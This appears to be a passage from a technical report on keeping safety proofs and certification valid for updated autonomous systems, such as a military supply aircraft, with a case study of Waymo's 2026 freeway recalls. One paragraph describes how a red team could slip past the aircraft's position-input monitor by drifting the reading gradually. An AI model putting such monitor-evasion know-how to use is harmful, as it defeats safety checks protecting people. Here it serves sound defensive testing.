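Retraining a neural network can change every weight, but an old proof may have enough margin to cover a small change. In the toy landing network, the contrast score could not exceed 0.3 for any noisy version of the picture, and the network reports an obstruction at 0.35. Suppose retraining changes one neuron from x − y to 1.05x − y. Since x is at most 0.7, the change adds at most 0.035 to the score, which stays below 0.35. If the neuron becomes 1.1x − y, the change can add up to 0.07, so the engineers have to run the tool again, and it would find a counterexample at x = 0.7 and y = 0.4, where the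 score is 0.37. Retraining from scratch usually changes the weights much more, so engineers then need a new proof.

### Reuse old trials at a discount

Testers can run every version on a fixed set of cases, called a regression set. For the landing network, they might use 10,000 randomly chosen pictures of sites, plus a separate set of sites where earlier versions failed. To compare two versions, they only need to examine the pictures on which the versions disagree. Suppose the versions disagree on 60 of the random pictures, and the new version is right on 40 and wrong on 20. Its error rate is 0.2 percentage points lower, with a standard error of about 0.08 points. Testing each version on a separate sample of 10,000 would give a standard error of about 0.14 points if each version fails about 1 time in 100. The testers should also look at the 20 new mistakes, since all of them might involve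 wires.

For live landings, testers can count each old trial as a fraction of a new one. Suppose the old network completed 299 landings without a failure. The new network then needs another 150 if each old landing counts as half, but only 30 if each counts as nine tenths. A retrained network that had become worse, and picked an obstructed site 3 times in 100 (three times the rate R2 allows), would pass the 150-landing test about 1% of the time and the 30-landing test about 40% of the time. Too high a fraction can let a bad update pass, and testers have no standard way to choose the fraction.

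They can avoid choosing a fraction by comparing the two networks on new pictures. The new network's failure probability can't exceed the old one's plus the probability that the new network fails where the old one succeeds. If the old network completed 598 landings without a failure, its failure probability is below 1 in 200 with 95% confidence. If the new network then makes no new mistakes on 598 pictures, the probability of a new mistake is also below 1 in 200 with 95% confidence. The new network's failure probability is therefore below 1 in 100, as R2 requires, with at least 90% confidence. This takes no new flights, but the pictures must be a fair sample of the sites the aircraft will meet.

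Testers should compare each new version with the network that flew the landings. If they compare it with the previous version instead, the allowances for new mistakes add up. Ten updates that could each add 1 new mistake in 2,000 would together raise the limit by 1 in 200.

### Update the assurance case automatically

Maintaining safety cases is still largely manual, expensive and error-prone, according to research cited in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025). The paper proposes sorting claims into valid, invalid and uncertain after each change. Engineers would then decide what to redo first based on each claim's importance for safety and the cost of renewing its evidence.

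So far they have built a plugin for one part of this process. When an engineer saves the file of required properties, the plugin reruns a model checker and rewrites the matching part of the assurance case. Changing the model of the robot doesn't trigger the plugin.

Abeywickrama and colleagues demonstrated their approach on a model of a robot that patrols a nuclear store, slows down when radiation passes one threshold and halts when it passes a higher one. A second model checker found no deadlock in the 209 states of the robot's safety controller. The researchers didn't use a physical robot or measure how much work the plugin saves, and they have not yet built the parts that would monitor the robot in service and handle later updates.

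One of their formulas illustrates a risk of automatic updates. According to its description, warning-level radiation always makes the robot switch to its slower mode, but the formula only requires that the robot be in that mode at some point while radiation is at the warning level. A robot that failed to slow down at the first warning but did so at the second would satisfy it. Unless somebody notices the difference, the plugin will copy the mistake into every new version of the case.

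Yan and colleagues automate more of the work. If the design changes but the requirements don't, their software can repeat the checks and update the case automatically. They tried it on models of control software for four systems: an unscrewing robot that adapts to new types of screw, a safety monitor for an underwater vehicle, a battery-powered mail delivery robot and a high-voltage controller that could cause a fire. They report that the approach was effective. It only renews evidence about software models, so testers would still have to fly the supply aircraft to measure its braking with a new battery.

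### Test after acceptance

The Department of Defense expects that future autonomous systems will probably need testing after acceptance, to find rare failures that earlier tests missed. It recommends monitoring systems through telemetry, data logs and user feedback; testing them regularly in realistic scenarios; having red teams try to make the fielded system fail; and analyzing the data collected. This work can disrupt operations and requires staff for as long as the system is in use, which will be difficult for test offices that have just lost people. The data also need protection, since an enemy who obtained the supply aircraft's flight logs would learn where the soldiers are.

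A red team might attack the monitor's position reading. The input manager would notice a sudden jump of 50 metres, so the team could shift the reading by 1 metre a second for a minute. If the aircraft accepts the false position, the error will reach 60 metres, far more than the 8 metres the proof allows.

The department's section on post-acceptance testing doesn't mention drift, which is a gradual change in a system's inputs or performance. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella, 2023) points out that relying on test scores means assuming that future data will resemble past data. Testers can use telemetry to check this assumption, for example by comparing the brightness of recent camera images with that of the test images.

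They can also watch for changes in failure rates, but detecting a change takes a long time when failures are rare. Suppose the fleet makes 2,000 flights a month, and the planner would be expected to head for the fence about twice a month. An alarm set at seven approaches a month would go off by chance about once in 18 years. If the rate tripled, the alarm would have about a 40% chance of going off each month, so testers would wait two and a half months on average. A company that updates its software weekly would have released about ten more versions by then.

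A broken proof assumption can show up much faster, because one full-strength stop below the assumed braking figure is enough to reveal it. But ordinary flights may never need full braking, so the telemetry may contain no such stop. The company could program each aircraft to make one full-strength stop after take-off, well inside the fence. Under the framework from Abeywickrama and colleagues, a stop below the assumed figure would automatically reopen the matching claim in the assurance case.

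### Waymo's freeway suspension

In November 2026 Waymo had to stop driverless freeway rides because its cars were still entering closed lanes, months after a software update meant to prevent this. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, describes the earlier incidents. In six incidents in April, cars drove past closure signs into construction zones on freeways in Phoenix. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. The software had failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

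Waymo restricted freeway driving and decided on 8 June to issue a recall, which for these cars meant a software update. It began installing the update on 16 June and resumed freeway driving from 25 June. The new software was supposed to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow down when it detected a possible one.

The judgement that the cars could return to freeways lasted less than five months. Waymo's later recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the cars from freeways, citing "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite earlier corrective action (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

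Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets. City rides continued, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026) adds that Waymo planned to continue testing with trained specialists.

On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole driverless fleet. The first concerns closed freeway lanes, and the cars are staying off freeways while Waymo works on a remedy. The second concerns officers directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. Waymo had finished the update for this second problem on 6 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

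The closed-lane incidents don't affect Waymo's crash comparison with human drivers, but they disprove the narrower claim that the June update had solved the problem. They don't provide a failure rate, because the reports don't include the number of closures the cars handled correctly.

The incidents also came in groups, with five on one day in April, seven on 18 May and three on 9 November. Cars with the same software may all make the same mistake at the same closure. If so, seven cars handling one closure correctly should count as closer to one success than to seven, and testers should count closures rather than cars.

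If incidents were independent, Waymo would need about 22 days without an incident, with as much freeway driving as before, to show that its next remedy at least halves the recent rate of 11 incidents in 40 days. Incidents come in groups, so it would need longer. Waymo can't collect this evidence from driverless cars in California during the ban, so it will have to rely on simulation and on test cars with specialists aboard. Those test cars will probably cover fewer miles.

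An older repair is also in doubt. In December 2025 Waymo issued a recall because cars that had stopped for a school bus could set off again while its lights were still flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) states that all the affected cars already had new software. In November 2026 NHTSA began investigating whether the update had worked. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place.

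### What an independent tester can still certify

With weekly updates, engineers keep changing the design after users receive it, so developmental and operational testing are hard to separate. The Department of Defense wants to replace them with continuous evaluation, which gives testers more chances to find faults but also makes them more dependent on the company that writes the updates and may control the telemetry. The Army should write direct access to the data into the contract.

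Independent testers can still certify the fence monitor, because it rarely needs to change. The certificate should list everything the proof depends on and lapse if any of it changes. Testers can also certify the conditions in which the aircraft may fly, and withdraw approval for some of them without grounding the fleet. California did much the same when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways but let them keep driving on city streets.

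For the learned components, testers can certify a procedure for approving updates. They would agree on pass marks in advance, keep their own test images and run every new version on them before it flies. The Department of Defense similarly recommends specifying acceptable ranges of behaviour before deployment. But a bad update can still pass. Waymo's field safety committee and safety board reviewed the construction-zone problem before the June update, and the cars still entered closed lanes in the autumn. Testers therefore also need the authority to suspend an approval.

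R3 is the hardest requirement to keep certified, because a three-week field exercise would span three weekly versions. The testers can ask the company to freeze the software during the exercise, and afterward have medics report whether each delivery was useful. If the share of useful deliveries falls well below the 90% seen in the exercise, or an update changes the screen that soldiers use, the testers should run a new exercise.
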